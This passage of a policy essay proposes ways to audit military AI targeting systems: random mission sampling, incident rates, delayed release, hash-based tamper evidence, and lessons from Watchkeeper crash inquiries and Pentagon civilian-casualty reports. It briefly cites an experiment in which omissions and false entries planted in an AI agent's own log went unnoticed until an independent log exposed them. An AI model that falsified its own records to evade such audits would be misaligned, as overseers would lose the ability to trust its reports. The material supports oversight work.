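If auditors find nothing in 29 missions, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10 percent of missions had a hidden incident, but they can't say that none did. An audit of this size would probably miss a single cover-up, since a sample of 29 missions out of 1,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including the mission involved.

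Auditors must draw their sample from all missions. If they draw it from the program's list of incidents, they can learn whether the program described those incidents accurately, but they cannot find any it left out. The list of missions also needs an independent source, because a program could remove embarrassing missions from its own list. Other offices keep fuel receipts, air traffic records and ammunition counts, and any of these could reveal a flight missing from the list.

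Auditors also have to recognize an incident when they see one. If they notice only half of the incidents in the recordings, checking 22 missions gives them a 68 percent chance of finding one, and they need to check 45 to get back to 90 percent. Anyone watching the video could spot a mislabeled bus. The Minab strike would have been harder to catch, because Maven's logs might have shown only an approved target from the official database. An auditor would have had to compare that entry with recent satellite images. A separate team could measure the auditors' skill by adding known errors to the recordings and counting how many they found.

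The DoD Inspector General (2026) has already done similar work on a related subject, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. Some passages of the May 13 report are blacked out, but readers can still learn that inspectors found the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. They can also read the inspectors' warning that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

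The inspectors also ran into limits that an AI audit would share. Offices had reported their own progress in a tracking tool, and one official called its data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified the entries, but the inspectors could not get into the tool to check. They could not make anyone act on their findings either. They recommended a plan to ensure that the department complied with the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one.

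### Counts with the number of missions beside them

A public count of incidents commits officials to a number that a later audit or leak could contradict. The count means little without the number of missions. Twelve incidents in 400 missions is 3 percent, while 20 in 4,000 is half a percent, so the program with more incidents may have the better model.

Officials should also publish how many missions someone reviewed. If they report no incidents in 4,000 missions, and auditors reviewed a random 300 of them and found none, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. If nobody reviewed any, the report is not evidence of a low rate. Outsiders can also use near misses to judge whether a program is looking for problems. A program that records many near misses and little serious harm probably is, but one that has had a serious accident and recorded no near misses probably isn't.

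Figures for a single system could show an enemy how often the military uses it or where it performs badly, so officials could round those figures or give them only to auditors and cleared legislators.

### Release on a fixed date

Officials can also commit to publishing a record later, when an enemy has less use for it. This doesn't help readers judge today's report, but a manager who expects the logs to become public in a year has more reason to describe them accurately now.

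The release date has to be early enough to matter to the people responsible. Program managers change jobs so often that many would leave before a two-year deadline. Release should also be automatic unless someone outside the program approves a delay. Otherwise the officials with the most to lose can keep postponing it, as Hegseth's advisers reportedly did with the Minab report.

### Fingerprints that reveal later changes

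Outsiders could also hold proof that a secret record has not changed, without being able to read it. Software can turn any file into a short code called a hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the file from the hash.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using hashes to check that a person had ordered each attack by a remotely operated weapon. The military would keep a recording of what the operator saw and did. A sealed device at the control station would store the recording's hash and the time. They called this device a "glass box" because anyone could study its design. A second device, on the weapon, would log when it fired. Inspectors from an international body would collect the hashes and could later ask for particular recordings.

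*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes that inspectors wait until a recording no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months and not much more than a year. They would choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. If the recording still produced the same hash, they would know nobody had altered it. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record such attacks, though the scheme still needs development and testing.

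The same method could protect the record of the buses. Before the sergeant could delete the model's labels, the software would save them and send a hash to an outside body, such as Congress's audit agency. If someone later changed "launcher" to "bus," the record's hash would no longer match the one sent. If someone destroyed the record, the outside body's hash would still show that it had existed. A program could also hash the model. CSET's *AI Verification* lists this among the ways inspectors could tell whether a weapon's software had changed since they approved it.

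The time stamps in a stolen collection of hashes would show how many attacks took place and when, so Altmann may be too optimistic in arguing that the collection would reveal nothing useful. An enemy could also guess the contents of a very short record, compute the hash of each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to every record prevents this guessing.

A program can hide the number and timing of its records by combining each day's hashes into one and sending only the combined hash. Public logs of website security certificates combine hashes in a similar way. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

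The outside body is essential because someone who controls both the records and the hashes can rewrite both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator controls the log that is supposed to reveal tampering, people still have to trust the operator.

Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao describes an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. Linking the entries with hashes exposed none of the 28, but a separate log kept outside that software exposed them all. For the drone, the second record could come from the exercise staff, who know where the buses were, or from a video link that another unit runs.

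### Britain's Watchkeeper inquiries

Britain has tried delayed release with its Watchkeeper drones, though they are not described as AI. The Ministry of Defence published its findings on five crashes that happened between 2014 and 2018. It issued full inquiry reports on four of them and released its findings on the fifth after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Crash | What investigators found | Findings published | Delay |
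|---|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2014 | The system wrongly concluded that it had landed, and pitched into the ground | August 2016 | 22 months |
| November 2, 2015 | Bad weather and software flaws | December 2016 | 13 months |
| February 3, 2017 | Icing | April 2019 | 26 months |
| March 24, 2017 | A probable computer failure that left a backup component out of action | April 2019 | 25 months |
| June 13, 2018 | The drone landed too far along and hit a tree | July 2019, on request | 13 months |

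The findings were embarrassing. The Army and the manufacturer, Thales, had both said Watchkeeper could fly in all weather. After the 2015 crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's own safety regulator, publicly said this was not true, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*. The two inquiries from 2017 recommended more than 50 changes to the drone, as well as changes to how crews flew it. A later head of the authority wrote that the ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the drone, according to Janes.

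These reports show that a defense ministry can publish blunt criticism of a weapon it is still using. Publication did not end the program. Britain chose in 2025 to keep Watchkeeper until 2027, although at least eight of the 54 drones had been lost, according to Army Technology. That could somewhat reassure managers elsewhere, but critics could reasonably ask whether the reports changed enough.

The average delay was about 20 months. The ministry had still not given the causes of the 2017 crashes when The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) covered them that November, even though it had grounded the rest of the fleet for four months. A 20-month delay may be tolerable for a drone that stays in service for over a decade, but it would be much too long for a general-purpose model that the Pentagon replaces within months.

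It is less clear whether Britain still publishes as much. Drone Wars UK's *Watchkeeper drones scrapped* cites press reports for the losses in 2020 and 2022, but it also cites them for earlier crashes that had published inquiries, so the citations don't show whether inquiries into the later losses were published. The Defence Safety Authority did publish an annual report on defense safety in August 2026 that mentioned the pressure to introduce new systems "at pace."

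Watchkeeper was also an easy case in that the size of the fleet was public, so a ministry that lost a drone would eventually have to explain why it had only 53. A drone that mislabels eleven buses still returns intact, so the fleet count would not reveal the error.

### The yearly count of civilian deaths

The closest American equivalent to a public AI incident count is the yearly report on civilian casualties, which Congress has required since 2018. Its figures have usually been much lower than independent ones. The Pentagon reported about 120 civilian deaths for 2018, down from nearly 800 for 2017. Watchdog groups had counted far more, according to Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018* (2019). Airwars says the military admitted to no more than a dozen civilian deaths in Yemen during Trump's first term.

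The Department of War's latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen that April. For 2024, the Pentagon had reported two deaths and two injuries worldwide, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

A month later, Costs of War published an independent count of civilian deaths from the Yemen strikes, *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), written by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights. It found that American strikes killed 213 civilians between late 2023 and mid-2025, 208 of them after Trump returned to office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon's figure is almost three-quarters of that 208, so the gap is much smaller than in some earlier years.

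The remaining gap between the two counts could narrow because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026. Both have weaknesses. The Pentagon did not interview witnesses or visit the sites of the three strikes. Mwatana has better access to local people but can't see the military's strike records, and witnesses in areas under Houthi control may not always speak freely.

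The details in the official report let outsiders find a mistake in it. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The report's totals match the table. If the text were right, the three strikes would have killed 132 people and injured 264. A reader who had only the yearly total could not have found the mistake.

Independent groups also help the military find cases. Outside organizations reported all 15 open incidents in Yemen. In the same report, the Pentagon acknowledged nine more deaths from 2018, one of them after civil society groups supplied new information about a strike in Somalia. But the report omits the number of strikes American forces carried out, so readers can't calculate a rate.

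The department is still legally required to report, and it sent the 2025 figures to Congress in August, but it has lost much of its ability to collect such figures. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026), which advises commands on civilian harm, had about 40 staff in January 2025 and has since lost roughly two-thirds of them. The data platform that the Army defunded was supposed to help the center with three of the nine tasks the law assigns it. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement to have the center.

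The next report will be a harder test because it should cover the war in Iran, including Minab. American forces used more than 10,000 munitions there (Human Rights Watch, 2026). One official told The Intercept (2026) that the unfinished Yemen cases were a bad sign for the work on Iran. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. This could help a small staff with a backlog, but if the assistant relies on the same outdated records as the targeting software, it may repeat the software's errors instead of finding them.

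Outside groups check official counts of civilian casualties, but they would never hear of an AI system's wrong label in an exercise, so a yearly count of AI misbehavior would have to rely on random audits instead.

### Would enemies piece the details together?

Published reports might expose sensitive information, and the risk is greatest for small programs. If only one unit uses a model, a single reported incident reveals a good deal about that unit.

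Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish figures about small towns, and often solve it by merging small groups or withholding very low numbers. The Pentagon could combine small programs and publish once a year. Before publication, a cleared team could try to deduce sensitive information from the draft and public sources, and officials could remove whatever made that possible. This test would give officials a better reason to withhold a figure than a general fear that someone might use it.

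### Would counts punish honest units?

They could, if superiors rank units only by the number of incidents. When Danish air traffic controllers began to report their mistakes freely, a careless reader of the totals might have thought that flying had become far more dangerous.

Random audits allow a fairer comparison than raw incident counts. Suppose two brigades each fly 400 missions. The first reports incidents in 20 of them. Auditors check 40 of its missions at random and find incidents in two, both already reported. The second brigade reports none, but auditors find incidents in four of the 40 missions they check. The first brigade looks worse on the raw count, but the second probably had incidents in about 40 missions.

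Superiors could therefore judge each unit by the share of audited incidents it had already reported. With so few incidents in each sample, superiors would need several audits before rewarding or punishing anyone. The department could publish its overall share and keep each unit's figures internal.

### What if the auditors are captured?

A weak audit can be worse than none, because people stop asking questions once an official has checked. Just Security reports concerns that the Pentagon's new inspector general may not be politically independent. The office still published its critical report on civilian harm in May 2026. The Intercept reports that a former Pentagon official who had led assessments of civilian harm called it a "whitewash" for downplaying the damage to the program. Outsiders can't easily tell which judgment is right without seeing the inspectors' evidence.

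Using two auditors with different superiors would help. The inspector general answers to the secretary of defense and Congress, while the Government Accountability Office works only for Congress, so it would be harder for one administration to replace the leaders of both. Both auditors should choose missions at random. The program could first file the hashes of its mission records, and the auditors could then select missions using numbers from a public lottery draw. Nobody could know beforehand which records to alter, and anyone could later confirm that the auditors had followed the draw.

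Auditors should also publish how many records they requested, how many they received and how many cases they could not decide. If they asked for 300 recordings and got 180, readers should give the verdict much less weight, even if all 180 were clean.
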